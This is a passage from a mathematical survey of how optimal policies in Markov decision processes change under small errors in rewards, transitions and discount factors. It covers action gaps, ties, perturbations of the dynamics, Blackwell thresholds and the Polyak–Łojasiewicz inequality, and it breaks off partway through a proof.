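The narrow limits all come from the same near-tie. With one item left, ordering two more is worth only $0.85 more than waiting, out of a total value of about $858. In every other state, the best action is better than any alternative by at least $5.50. Whether the policy is robust to an error in the ordering cost depends on the direction of the error.

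With a smallest gap of $0.85 and γ = 0.9, the general margin allows each reward to be wrong by only about 4 cents, whereas the ordering cost can rise by $1.73. The general margin is so much smaller because it covers errors that push each reward in the worst possible direction. A wrong ordering cost affects every order alike, so its effects on the two options partly cancel. Tan and Hartman find that the tolerance can shrink but not grow if the errors may vary from period to period. Under mild assumptions, it does shrink for problems like the shop's when the closest competing action changes the stock level at which the shop reorders.

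### Rewards that drift

These ranges compare one fixed problem with another. In many applications, the reward and dynamics change continually, for example because users' tastes shift or a machine wears out. In *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026) describe such a change as a smooth path through the space of MDPs and study how the solution changes along it.

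They first show that if the action gap is above some positive threshold in every state at one point of the path, the optimal policy stays the same on some stretch of the path around that point. They also prove that if Q* moves by at most ε, the smallest gap falls by at most 2ε. Both facts are familiar from the margin above, but they add a method for applying them as the problem changes. They bound how fast Q* is changing at each moment, sum this bound along the path, and identify a "gap-safe" region in which Q* has moved little and the gap is still above the threshold. Because the bound uses the actual speed of the drift, the safe stretch is long when the problem changes slowly.

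The paper's main theorem bounds how far Q*, rather than the policy, can move between two points on the path. The bound has one term for the total drift, another for how much the rate of drift varies, and a third that grows when the path passes through ties or stays near them. For drifting rewards, the first term is enough, because the Lipschitz bound holds even when the path crosses a tie. The near-tie term is more useful as a warning that the policy might switch than as part of a bound on values.

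Zhang, Imani and Lan ran an experiment with states arranged in a ring, where they could compute everything exactly. The bound exceeded how far Q* actually moved by a modest factor, and the gap-safe regions left out the stretches with near-ties. They then built a wrapper for standard learning algorithms that estimates drift and near-ties from recent experience. The wrapper makes the algorithms' learning more cautious when the drift is fast or uneven, and slows target updates when two actions are nearly tied.

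They tested this on four simulated control tasks with three algorithms each. Under noisy drift, the wrapper improved the final return in all twelve combinations. It raised one algorithm's final return on a lunar-landing task from 105 to 263, while the gains on the Acrobot task were between 5% and 16%. Halfway through training, however, two of the algorithms were doing worse on the lunar-landing task with the wrapper than without it. These results show that adapting to drift helps, but the wrapper changes several settings at once, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from detecting near-ties. The reported scores measure returns, not whether the policies themselves became steadier.

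### Boundaries between states

A margin based on the smallest gap becomes tiny for the whole problem if even one unimportant state has a near-tie. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) instead considers each state separately and proves that if Q* shifts by at most ε, the optimal action can change only in states whose gap is at most 2ε. This holds whatever causes the shift, including estimation error in a learned Q*.

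This matters most when the states form a continuum. Pokou divides the state space into regions by optimal action and proves that if Q* varies continuously with the state, the gap is zero on every boundary between two regions. (These boundaries are in state space, unlike the walls of the cones, which are in reward space.) So in a connected state space, every optimal policy that uses more than one action has a tie somewhere, which makes both the smallest gap and the margin zero.

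For example, suppose a thermostat should heat below 19 degrees and not above, and the gap between the two actions' values grows by 0.5 for each degree away from 19. At 19 degrees the actions tie, so even a tiny change in the reward may move the switching point. But if Q* shifts by at most 0.01, the action can change only where the gap is at most 0.02, which is within 0.04 degrees of the old switching point. The largest total variation distance between the old and new policies at any temperature is 1, but nobody in the house would notice the difference. The more slowly the gap rises on either side of the switching point, the farther a small shift in Q* can move that point.

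Pokou also argues that the boundaries are simple in many practical problems, such as managing stock or queues, so that one can describe or learn a policy by locating a few thresholds. But his proofs of this claim assume both that higher actions become relatively more attractive in higher states and that they become relatively less attractive. Both assumptions can hold only if the difference in value between two actions is the same in all states that the ordering can compare, and then there is no threshold between those states. The stability theorem doesn't use these assumptions. His simulations, each repeated thirty times, mainly test how well a learner can reconstruct boundaries from an oracle's actions alone, and he reports that the results agree with the theory.

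### Almost every reward has a unique optimum

In one sense, ties are extremely rare, so their effects might not matter much. In a finite MDP, a tie can occur only on a wall of some cone. The walls are finite in number and each has one dimension fewer than the space of rewards, so together they have zero volume. If we draw every entry of the reward table at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exact tie between optimal actions is zero.

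A small change in rewards can also break a tie, using the same kind of bonus that singled out one policy near the zero reward. Suppose we add a bonus h > 0 to the reward for the action that a chosen optimal policy takes in each state. An agent that deviates for one step misses one bonus, so the chosen policy becomes the only optimal one, with a gap of at least h in every state. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a similar construction for problems with a fixed number of steps. It shows that, close to any MDP with almost no gap, there is one with a larger gap and the same optimal policy, and that changing only the rewards is enough to reach it.

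In a finite MDP, then, the rewards without a unique optimal policy form a set of zero volume. Rewards with a unique optimal policy exist arbitrarily close to any given reward, and because each has a positive gap, all sufficiently close rewards also have a unique optimal policy. Mathematicians have looked for similar results when states or actions are continuous, where counting walls no longer works.

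Ortega-Gutiérrez, Montes-de-Oca and Lemus-Rodríguez (2016), in *Uniqueness of Optimal Policies as a Generic Property*, treat discounted cost-minimization problems with very general states and actions. The cost must be nonnegative and must not jump upward in the limit, and the actions whose cost is below any given level must form a compact set. The transition probabilities must vary continuously in a strong sense, and at least one policy must have a finite total cost. Finite problems with nonnegative costs meet all these conditions. The proof makes an optimal policy uniquely optimal by adding a small penalty to the cost, proportional to the distance between the action taken and the action that policy would take. The penalty is zero for the chosen policy, so its total cost stays the same, and every other policy now does worse than it.

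This shows that every such problem is arbitrarily close to one with a unique optimal policy, provided that the distances between actions are bounded, so that the penalty is small everywhere. The word "generic" in the title implies the stronger claim that problems with a unique optimal policy are typical. Closeness alone doesn't establish this, since the rational and irrational numbers both come arbitrarily close to every real number. The paper's closing remarks acknowledge this and leave genericity open.

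The result improves on an earlier one by the same group. *Nonuniqueness versus Uniqueness of Optimal Policies in Convex Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Montes-de-Oca, Lemus-Rodríguez and Salem-Silva, 2013) assumes convex costs and adds a small multiple of the squared action, which also makes the optimum unique and changes the optimal value only slightly. But this penalty favors small actions, so it determines which policy is selected, whereas the later construction can single out any optimal policy.

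Leizarowitz and Zaslavski (2007), in *Uniqueness and Stability of Optimal Policies of Finite State Markov Decision Processes*, do prove genericity for a different class of problems. They consider long-run costs in problems with finitely many states, a compact set of actions, and the same best achievable average cost from every starting state. They define a distance between these problems and show that the set of problems with essentially unique and stable optimal actions contains a countable intersection of open dense sets. This is the usual topological meaning of "generic", but it doesn't imply probability 1, because a generic set can have zero volume.

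### Why real tasks have ties anyway

All these theorems let each entry of the reward vary independently, but people who design rewards write a short rule, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. The rewards that follow such a rule form a tiny part of the space of all rewards, and they can all lie on the walls between cones, where optimal actions tie.

Ties often arise because the order of actions doesn't matter. Suppose a robot in an empty warehouse has to reach a shelf ten cells east and ten cells north, and gets a reward only on arrival. Every shortest route has ten steps east and ten north, in any order, so there are 184,756 of them. Going east and going north are equally good in 100 cells, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ ways to break the ties, or more than 10³⁰. Making the reward larger or smaller, or changing the discount factor, leaves all these ties in place.

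Opening moves in noughts and crosses can tie for two reasons. If the reward depends only on the result and the opponent plays perfectly, all nine moves tie because each leads to a draw. The four corners also tie because of symmetry, since rotating the board turns one into another. No symmetry links the center to the corners, so they would probably have different values against an opponent who sometimes makes mistakes. The corners would still tie with each other, as long as the mistakes didn't depend on how the board was turned. A tie due to symmetry survives every change that preserves the symmetry, but any change that doesn't, however small, can break the tie.

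Rewards that depend only on the final answer, as in Xu's example of the made-up justification, produce many more ties. With no discount for length, every text that ends in the correct answer gets the same reward, including clear proofs, rambling ones, proofs in another language and lucky guesses. With a discount for each word, correct texts tie only if they have the same length, but many still do.

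The noise in any real reward almost surely breaks every tie, so the optimal policy is unique, as the theorems predict. It is still unstable, because the noise determines which policy is optimal. If we add an independent random error of up to 0.001 to each reward in the warehouse, there will almost certainly be only one best route, but a second set of random errors will almost certainly give a different one. If the reward comes from a model trained on human judgments, retraining it on slightly different data is like drawing the errors again.

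### Why the smallest gap is usually tiny

If the optimal policy is unique, the gap is positive but can be arbitrarily small. In large problems, the smallest gap tends to be very small because there are many states. If the gaps in n states were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the smallest would on average be 1/(n + 1). With a million states, this is about one millionth, and at γ = 0.99 the safety margin is about 0.000000005. Real gaps aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but few people know their rewards that accurately.

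Pokou's state-by-state theorem gives a more reassuring result for the same example. If Q* shifts by at most 0.001, the optimal action can change only in states with a gap of at most 0.002, or about 2,000 of the million. How much these changes matter depends on which states they occur in. A different action in a state that the agent never reaches has no effect, so Zhang, Imani and Lan suggest measuring the gap only over states that matter for the objective. But changing the action at the start may lead the agent to a completely different part of the problem, where it behaves differently even though its policy there hasn't changed.

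Gaps also shrink when the agent acts more often, because the gap in Q* is the value lost by taking the wrong action for one step and then acting optimally. If a robot loses 1 unit of value per second by steering the wrong way, the gap is about 0.1 when it chooses an action every tenth of a second and about 0.01 when it chooses every hundredth. The values themselves stay about the same. An error of 0.05 in a learned Q* would do no harm at the slower rate, where it takes two such errors in opposite directions to close the gap, but it can easily reverse the order of two actions at the faster rate. The guaranteed reward margin, (1 − γ)D/2, shrinks even faster than the gap. A step that is ten times shorter makes both D and 1 − γ about ten times smaller, so the margin becomes about a hundred times smaller, while the reward per step falls only tenfold. This shrinkage affects only choices that the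 agent can correct at the next step. In the two-room problem, the agent can't leave the room it enters, so the gap there doesn't depend on the length of the step.

Zhang, Imani and Lan cite *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare et al., 2016) on how fragile decisions are near ties. That paper proposed replacing the standard Bellman update with updates that widen the gaps between learned action values but still lead to an optimal policy. Wider gaps make estimation errors less likely to reverse the order of two actions. They don't make the policy more robust to changes in the reward, because each policy is still optimal for the same set of rewards.

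## What changes when the dynamics are perturbed instead of the reward?

An error in the reward matters only at the steps where the agent collects that reward, but an error in the transition probabilities also changes which states the agent visits afterwards, so its effects build up. With discounting, optimal values still vary continuously and optimal policies still jump at ties, but a much smaller error can change either.

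Suppose two MDPs have the same rewards, all between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities P₁ and P₂ whose total variation distance is at most t for every state and action. Write V₁ and V₂ for their optimal values and Q₁ and Q₂ for their optimal action values, and let D be the largest difference between Q₁ and Q₂. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a) = γ · Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) · [V₁(s′) − V₂(s′)] + γ · Σ [P₁(s′ | s, a) − P₂(s′ | s, a)] · V₂(s′).

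The sum on the left is at most D, for the same reason as with rewards. The sum on the right is the difference between two averages of V₂. Turning one distribution into the other means moving at most t of the probability, so the averages differ by at most t times the span of V₂, which is its highest value minus its lowest. Therefore D ≤ γD + γ · t · span(V₂), and so

D ≤ γ · t · span(V₂)/(1 − γ).

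All values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the span is at most 1/(1 − γ), which gives

D ≤ γt/(1 − γ)².

The constant γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ = 0.9 and 9,900 when γ = 0.99. For a change in the reward, the constants are 10 and 100.

Kara and Yüksel prove a bound of the same form, and their proof shows why 1 − γ is squared. Each step adds at most one one-step error, so after k steps the probabilities of histories under the two models differ by at most k times that error. Discounting multiplies the effect at step k by γᵏ, and the sum of kγᵏ over all k is γ/(1 − γ)². The bound holds for every fixed policy, so a policy that is optimal for the wrong model loses at most twice the bound when used in the true model. The proof also covers continuous states and controllers that see only noisy measurements.

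The bound also implies that if the smallest action gap is g, a transition error with t below (1 − γ)²g/(2γ) cannot change the optimal policy.

### Curved boundaries

The rewards for which a policy is optimal form a cone with flat sides, because a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards. The value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because the probability of reaching a state in several steps involves products of these probabilities. The conditions for a policy to be optimal are therefore polynomial inequalities in the transition probabilities, and their boundaries can curve. The boundaries stay flat if only the probabilities for a single state and action change.

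Suppose an agent can try to reach a prize through two doors in a row, which open with probabilities p and q, or take a safe option worth half as much as the prize. The safe option is best when pq is below 0.5, so it is best when p = 1 and q = 0.45, and also when p = 0.45 and q = 1. If we average these two models, p and q are both 0.725 and pq is about 0.53, so the agent should try the doors. Two models can thus have the same optimal policy while their average has a different one. This can't happen with rewards, because the rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex cone, which contains the average of any two of its members. The difference matters when someone learns several models of an environment and averages them.

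Some ties remain however the dynamics change. If all rewards are zero, for example, all policies tie whatever the transition probabilities are. Changing the dynamics can break a tie only if some states are worth more than others.

### A leaking room

In the two-room problem, room A pays 1 per step and room B pays 1 + x. Now suppose that at each step, room B leaks with probability d: the agent falls into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. The value of being in room B satisfies

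V(B) = 1 + x + γ(1 − d) · V(B), and so V(B) = (1 + x)/(1 − γ + γd).

The leak works like extra discounting that applies only in room B. Room A is worth 1/(1 − γ), so B is the better choice when (1 + x)(1 − γ) is greater than 1 − γ + γd, which means

d < x(1 − γ)/γ.

With x = 0.01, the optimal choice switches from room B to room A at a leak of about 0.0011 when γ = 0.9 and about 0.0001 when γ = 0.99. The reward inside room B, in contrast, has to fall by 0.01 before A is as good, whatever γ is. When γ = 0.9, a leak of 0.0011 is enough because it lowers room B's value by about 1%, and B is only 1% better than A to begin with. This happens even though the room lasts 900 steps on average and a reward 50 steps away counts for only half a percent of its face value.

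Such small probabilities are hard to measure. If the leak is 0.0001, someone who watches room B for 5,000 steps has a 60% chance of seeing no leak.

The leak also shows that the squared constant is necessary. When x = 0, a leak of d lowers the value of room B by γd/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γd)]. For small d this is almost exactly γd/(1 − γ)², the largest change that the bound allows.

The result is very different if the agent can recover. Suppose the state outside room B has a door that takes the agent straight back in at the next step. Then V(B) = (1 + x)/[(1 − γ)(1 + γd)], and the choice flips at d = x/γ. This is about 0.011 when γ = 0.9 and 0.010 when γ = 0.99, so the tolerance hardly depends on γ. The span version of the bound explains why. The door reduces the difference in value between the room and the state outside from as much as 1/(1 − γ) to about 1, because the agent now loses only one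 step's reward when it falls.

### Long-run averages

Some problems have no natural discount factor. The operators of a factory or communication network that runs indefinitely may care about the average reward per step over a very long run. Without a leak, this average is 1 in room A and 1.01 in room B. If room B has any positive leak and no door, the agent eventually falls out and earns nothing from then on, so the average in room B is 0. This is true even if the fall takes a billion steps, because rewards earned in a finite time don't affect the long-run average.

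The optimal policy therefore switches from B to A as soon as d is positive, and the optimal average reward drops from 1.01 to 1. Without room A, it would drop to 0. The optimal value jumps here along with the optimal policy, whereas with discounting only the policy could jump.

| Objective | Leak at which A becomes better, no door | Leak at which A becomes better, with a door |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.0011 | 0.0111 |
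| γ = 0.99 | 0.00010 | 0.0101 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.000010 | 0.0100 |
| Long-run average | any positive leak | 0.01 |

Recurrent classes explain this. Under a fixed policy, a recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves after entering, and in which it keeps returning to every state. Without a leak or a door, room B and the state outside are each a recurrent class. Adding a leak but no door removes room B's class, because the agent now visits the room only temporarily. With a door, room B and the state outside contain one recurrent class both before and after the leak appears. The leak only expands that class from the room to include the state outside.

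Control theorists call a change in the dynamics a singular perturbation if it alters the recurrent classes so that the long-run share of time spent in some state jumps, and a regular perturbation if these shares change continuously.

Under a singular perturbation, the average reward may have no single limit as the perturbation shrinks, which is worse than a jump. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, with probability d₁ from the first to the second and d₂ from the second to the first. It spends a share d₂/(d₁ + d₂) of its time in the first room. If the first room gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, the average reward equals this share. It depends only on the ratio of d₁ to d₂, so it can be anything between 0 and 1 however small both probabilities are.

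If the leaks shrink in a fixed proportion, the average reward of each policy does approach a limit. More generally, if every transition probability changes by a fixed number times ε, the long-run shares of time are ratios of polynomials in ε. They therefore converge as ε goes to 0, and one deterministic policy is optimal for all sufficiently small positive ε. Finding it requires comparing the limits of the policies' average rewards instead of solving the problem with ε = 0. For the leaking room without a door, these limits favor A, whereas the problem with ε = 0 favors B. With discounting, any policy that is optimal at ε = 0 is still nearly optimal for small ε.

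The conflict doesn't arise under average reward either if every policy has exactly one recurrent class in the original problem. The optimal average reward is also continuous if the agent can get from any state to any other by some choice of actions, since it can then always return to the states where it can earn the highest average reward.

As γ approaches 1, a discounted value times 1 − γ approaches the average reward, so multiplying the discounted bound by 1 − γ suggests that an error of size t moves the optimal average reward by at most t times a span. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) prove a bound of this kind in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, assuming that every policy has exactly one recurrent class under every model considered. The span is the largest advantage in total reward that one starting state can have over another. If t times this span is within the accuracy someone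 needs, they can ignore the error and solve the original problem. But the span itself can be unstable. For any fixed error size, Yang, Chen and Chi construct problems in which the original span and the span under the worst-case model take any two prescribed values of at least 1.

### Changing the discount factor

The optimal policy can also switch when only the discount factor γ changes. In the leaking room without a door, B is better exactly when the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ is greater than d/x. A patient agent has ρ close to 0. With a leak of d = 0.0001 and x = 0.01, the switch happens at ρ = 0.01, or γ ≈ 0.990. An agent with γ = 0.98 chooses B, and one with γ = 0.995 chooses A.

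David Blackwell showed in 1962 that a finite MDP always has a policy that remains optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, and the Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In the leaking room, A is Blackwell optimal for every positive leak, and the threshold approaches 1 as the leak shrinks. With no leak, B is best for every γ and the threshold is 0. The threshold can therefore jump when the dynamics change slightly, as Boone and Tuynman (2025) note for MDPs in general in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*.

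Since the leak can be any positive number, no single discount factor is close enough to 1 for all problems. One can get a general bound by restricting the numbers in the problem. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, assume n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. They prove that the interest rate at the threshold is at least

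1/(4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C),

where C is the number of ways to choose (n + 1)/2 items, rounded down, from n + 1. Their proof needs to compare only policies that differ in a single state. The difference in value between two such policies has the same sign as a polynomial in ρ with whole-number coefficients, and the positive roots of such a polynomial can't be too close to 0 unless its coefficients are huge.

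For ten states, rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and probabilities in whole percentages, the bound is about 5 × 10⁻²². A better proof could not raise it above 10⁻¹⁸, because Allamigeon and colleagues construct a problem of the same size whose threshold is at most that. In their problem, the agent can either do nothing or keep taking a negative reward for a small chance to start along a chain of states. At each link it usually drops back to the start, but if it reaches the end, it collects a positive reward forever. Trying for the chain is optimal only when the discount factor γ is extremely close to 1. Standard algorithms take longer as γ approaches 1, so running them with a discount factor this close to 1 is infeasible.

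If the dynamics are deterministic, M is 1 and the hard example no longer works. The best known deterministic examples have thresholds that shrink like exp(−c(n log n)^(1/3)) for some constant c, far more slowly than the lower bound does. How close to 0 the threshold can get in deterministic problems is an open question.

### Ties that no test can confirm

Many policies tie on average reward, because reward earned in a finite time doesn't affect it. Bias optimality, a stricter criterion, breaks these ties by comparing the reward that policies collect early on beyond their long-run average. Further criteria break the remaining ties, and the policies that satisfy all of them are Blackwell optimal.

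Boone and Tuynman ask whether an agent that doesn't know the MDP can learn which policies these are. In their example, the dynamics are deterministic and only one number, θ, is unknown. One policy earns 2 per step in the long run and can pick up an immediate reward of 3. The other earns 2 + θ per step, with an immediate reward of 0. The second policy is the only optimal one when θ is positive, and the first is the only optimal one when θ is negative. At θ = 0 their long-run rewards are equal, so the immediate reward makes the first policy optimal. Exactly one policy is therefore optimal for every θ, but to be sure which one it is at θ = 0, the learner would have to rule out every tiny positive θ. No statistical test can do this, because the observed rewards are noisy.

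Boone and Tuynman prove that this holds generally. They consider MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and learners that must stop after a finite time and name an optimal policy with a small, preset probability of error. Such a learner exists for a given MDP if and only if the MDP has a unique "Bellman optimal" policy. Roughly, only one policy has no better alternative in any state, judged by that policy's own long-run average and early rewards. The condition is the same for all the criteria, including plain average reward. At θ = 0, both policies in the example have the best average, but a learner that recommends either can't rule out a tiny θ that would make its recommendation wrong.

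A learner can still make recommendations whose probability of being wrong goes to zero. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats actions as tied if they are within a tolerance of each other, then applies the next criterion to those that remain. After t steps the tolerance is t^(−1/4), which shrinks more slowly than typical estimation errors, so true ties stay within it and false ones eventually fall outside it. When there is a tie, however, the learner has no way to determine when it can stop.

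### Models that converge to the true system

With finitely many states, a model whose transition probabilities are all nearly right has small total variation error, so the discounted bounds apply. In continuous spaces, a sequence of models can converge to the true system in several ways, and it matters which one holds. Under weak convergence, the average of every bounded continuous function of the next state converges. Setwise convergence extends this to bounded discontinuous functions, and convergence in total variation also requires the averages of all functions bounded by 1 to converge at a common rate. A model built directly from data often converges only weakly. A finite sample puts all its probability on finitely many points, so its total variation distance from any distribution with a density is always 1.

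Kara and Yüksel show that none of these is enough if it holds only for each fixed state and action. In one example, the action is a number u between 0 and 1, and under model n the next state is equally likely to be anywhere between uⁿ and 1 + uⁿ. For any fixed u below 1, uⁿ goes to 0 as n grows, so the next state in the true system is between 0 and 1. (If u = 1, it is between 1 and 2.) The cost is lowest when the interval starts at about 0.37. Under model n, choosing the nth root of 0.37 achieves this, but no action does in the true system. The optimal cost is therefore 1.1 per step under every model but about 1.42 in the true system. The models' optimal policies are still optimal in the true system, since every action below 1 has the same effect there.

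Conversely, the predicted cost can be right while the policy is bad. In another of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the agent starts at 0, and in model n it moves to 1 − 1/n and stays there at no cost. In the true system, it moves to exactly 1, where it could also stay at no cost. The optimal cost from the start is therefore zero in every model and in the true system. But the agent never reaches 1 in any model, so a policy can be optimal from the start in the models even if it takes an action at 1 that costs 3. In the true system, this policy incurs a cost of 3 at every later step.

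This policy isn't optimal in the usual sense, because it would do badly starting from 1. Kara and Yüksel prove that if the models' policies are optimal from every starting state, their cost in the true system converges to the best possible, even if the models converge only weakly. The theorem also requires that costs be bounded and continuous, that actions form a compact set, that transitions vary continuously, and that the models converge even when the state and action change with n. The example with uⁿ fails this last condition, because the chosen action moves toward 1 as n grows. If the models converge in total variation as the action changes with n, the policies need to be optimal only from the actual starting point. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (2020) studies the same questions for long-run average costs.

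Many controllers receive only noisy measurements of the state. They act on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and update it with every measurement. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, allow errors in both the dynamics and the sensor model. They analyze the case where only the policy comes from the wrong model and the more realistic case where the controller also updates its beliefs with that model. In each case, they give an explicit bound on the loss in performance in terms of the size of the errors.

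If nearby states produce similar distributions of measurements, it can be enough for the model's dynamics to be close to the true dynamics in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A model that predicts a slightly wrong position is close to the truth in Wasserstein distance, but not in total variation.

Demirci and colleagues show that the error in a sensor model must be measured in total variation. Suppose a sensor always reads 0, but its model says that it reads 0 in one state and 0.001 in another. The modeled readings identify the state, while the real ones give no information about it, even though the two differ by at most 0.001.

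The bounds extend to long-run average cost if differences between beliefs shrink on average from one step to the next. The best average cost is then the same for every initial belief, so a mistake about the starting point has no lasting effect. Having a single recurrent class similarly removes the dependence on the starting state.

### Good performance from an unstable policy

All these results about wrong models bound the loss in performance but not the change in the policy. Suppose the true leak is 0.0012 but the model uses 0.0010, with x = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The policy computed from the model chooses room B instead of A, which lowers the agent's value by only 0.007 out of 9. If the true leak is exactly at the switching point, the policy could keep switching between A and B however accurate the model becomes.

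The proofs don't require the policies to converge. A lemma from Demirci and colleagues bounds the difference in cost when the same policy runs in two models, without requiring the policy to vary continuously with the belief. Conversely, information about optimal actions doesn't guarantee good performance. Kara and Yüksel point out that an earlier theorem on the convergence of sets of optimal actions doesn't establish whether robustness holds without further assumptions on the true system.

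Performance can also jump when the learning algorithm doesn't find optimal policies. Upside-down reinforcement learning trains a policy by supervised learning to repeat the actions that previously led to a given goal in a given number of steps. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy's success at reaching goals varies continuously near deterministic dynamics, but gives an example with random dynamics where it jumps. The learned policies can be discontinuous in the dynamics from the second round of training. The paper also establishes a form of continuity at deterministic dynamics as the number of rounds grows, in two special cases, one of which has a unique optimal policy.

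Some results do limit how far optimal decisions move. *Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision Process* (Yang, Chen and Xu, 2026) studies problems with finitely many stages and continuous decisions, such as how much energy to store. It bounds how much both the optimal value and the set of optimal solutions change when the probability distributions change. At the leaking room's switching point, where A and B tie, no bound on the change in optimal solutions can shrink with the size of the error. One way to rule out such jumps between solutions is to assume that the objective worsens at a certain rate as decisions move away from the optimum.

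## Does a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality make the optimum unique and its movement bounded?

Assuming a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality does not make the optimum unique. It limits how far the set of optimal policies can move only if the same constant works for every perturbed problem, which excludes changes that break ties.

The inequality applies to policies that depend on a list of numbers w, the parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Let f(w) be an objective to minimize. In an MDP, this could be the loss, meaning the optimal value minus the value of the policy with parameters w. The gradient ∇f(w) lists the slope of f in each parameter, and f* is the lowest value of f. The PL inequality is

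½‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ m · (f(w) − f*) for every w,

where m is a positive constant. In words, the slope can be small only where the objective is close to its best value.

Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published a version of the inequality in 1963, Polyak in Russian and Łojasiewicz in French (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2026, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*). Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt made its name popular in 2016.

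### What the inequality gives

At a stationary point the gradient, and so the left side of the inequality, is zero, which means f(w) must equal f*. Every stationary point is therefore globally optimal. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) also shows that gradient descent converges quickly. If the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved, each step of size 1/K multiplies f(w) − f* by at most 1 − m/K.

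The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality is a strong condition because it rules out suboptimal stationary points. Typical neural-network training objectives have such points. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) constructs a reinforcement-learning problem that has one even though its policies are smooth and its values can be represented exactly.

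The inequality also implies quadratic growth. The proof uses gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent, in which w always moves straight downhill. Per unit of distance, f falls by ‖∇f‖, so √(f − f*) falls by ‖∇f‖/(2√(f − f*)). By the PL inequality, this is at least √(m/2). The square root can't fall below zero, so the whole path from w has a length of at most √(2(f(w) − f*)/m). A path of finite length converges, and its endpoint is stationary and therefore optimal. If S is the solution set, the distance from w to S is no longer than the path, and so

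f(w) − f* ≥ (m/2) · dist(w, S)².

Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, state this classical result with the same constant. Putting it back into the PL inequality gives the error bound

‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ m · dist(w, S),

which means that a point with a small gradient must be close to a solution.

Quadratic growth is weaker, because it allows local minima that aren't global. The conditions are equivalent for convex functions with a Lipschitz continuous gradient. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023) shows that they are also equivalent, up to constants, near the solutions of any twice continuously differentiable function.

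### When is the optimum unique?

The function f(w₁, w₂) = w₁² satisfies the PL inequality with m = 2, because half its squared gradient is 2w₁², which equals 2f. But w₂ has no effect on f, so every point on the line w₁ = 0 is a solution. Solution sets can also be curved. Ben Nejma (2025), in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity*, points out that (w₂ − g(w₁))² satisfies the inequality for any smooth function g, and its solutions form the graph of g.

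This matters only if w₂ affects the policy. If w₂ is a redundant weight, all the solutions are the same policy, but they are different policies if w₂ changes, for example, a language model's writing style without changing its reward.

Strong convexity guarantees a unique minimizer. A function is strongly convex if, for some m > 0, it lies above each of its tangent planes by at least (m/2) times the squared distance from the point of contact. If such a function had two minimizers, the point halfway between them would have a lower value than either, which is impossible. Strong convexity implies the PL inequality with the same m, but the converse is false. Of the ten related conditions that Karimi and colleagues compare in their 2026 retrospective, only strong convexity and one close relative guarantee uniqueness.

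If another argument shows that S is a single point, the PL inequality implies that the objective grows at least quadratically around that point. Ben Nejma proves that S is a single point if it is bounded and f is twice continuously differentiable and satisfies the PL inequality on the whole space. Boumal and colleagues derive the same result for infinitely differentiable functions from a more general description of the solution sets.

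In the proof of Ben Nejma's theorem, every point in space follows gradient flow to its endpoint. The endpoint depends continuously on the starting point, and points already in S don't move, so the flow continuously contracts the whole space onto S. The space is in one piece and has no holes, so the same is true of S.

Next, the second derivatives show that S has no edges. At a solution, the PL inequality makes the curvature in each principal direction either zero or at least m. The number of flat directions can't change along S, because some curvature would then have to pass through the values between 0 and m. So near every point, S looks like a piece of a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space, with the same dimension throughout. A closed and bounded set like this always has a hole, as a circle or a sphere does, unless its dimension is zero. Since S is in one piece and has no hole,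 it is a single point.

Each condition in the theorem is necessary:

- **Smoothness.** The squared distance from a number w to the interval from 0 to 1 satisfies the PL inequality, and its solution set is bounded, but every point of the interval is a solution. Its second derivative jumps from 0 to 2 at the ends of the interval.
- **A bounded solution set.** The function w₁² has a whole line of solutions.
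- **The whole space.** At the tie in the two-room problem, every probability of choosing B between 0 and 1 has zero loss. A constant function is perfectly smooth and satisfies the inequality with any m. The theorem doesn't apply because probabilities can't leave the interval.

The last case matters for reinforcement learning, because a table of action probabilities always lies in a bounded region.

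### How far can the solution set move?

Let f₁ and f₂ be the objectives before and after a perturbation of size e, with solution sets S₁ and S₂. Suppose both satisfy the PL inequality with constant m, and their gradients differ by at most Le at every point. Let w be any point in S₁.

∇f₁(w) = 0, because w minimizes f₁.

‖∇f₂(w)‖ ≤ Le, because the two gradients differ by at most Le.

m · dist(w, S₂) ≤ ‖∇f₂(w)‖, by the error bound for f₂.

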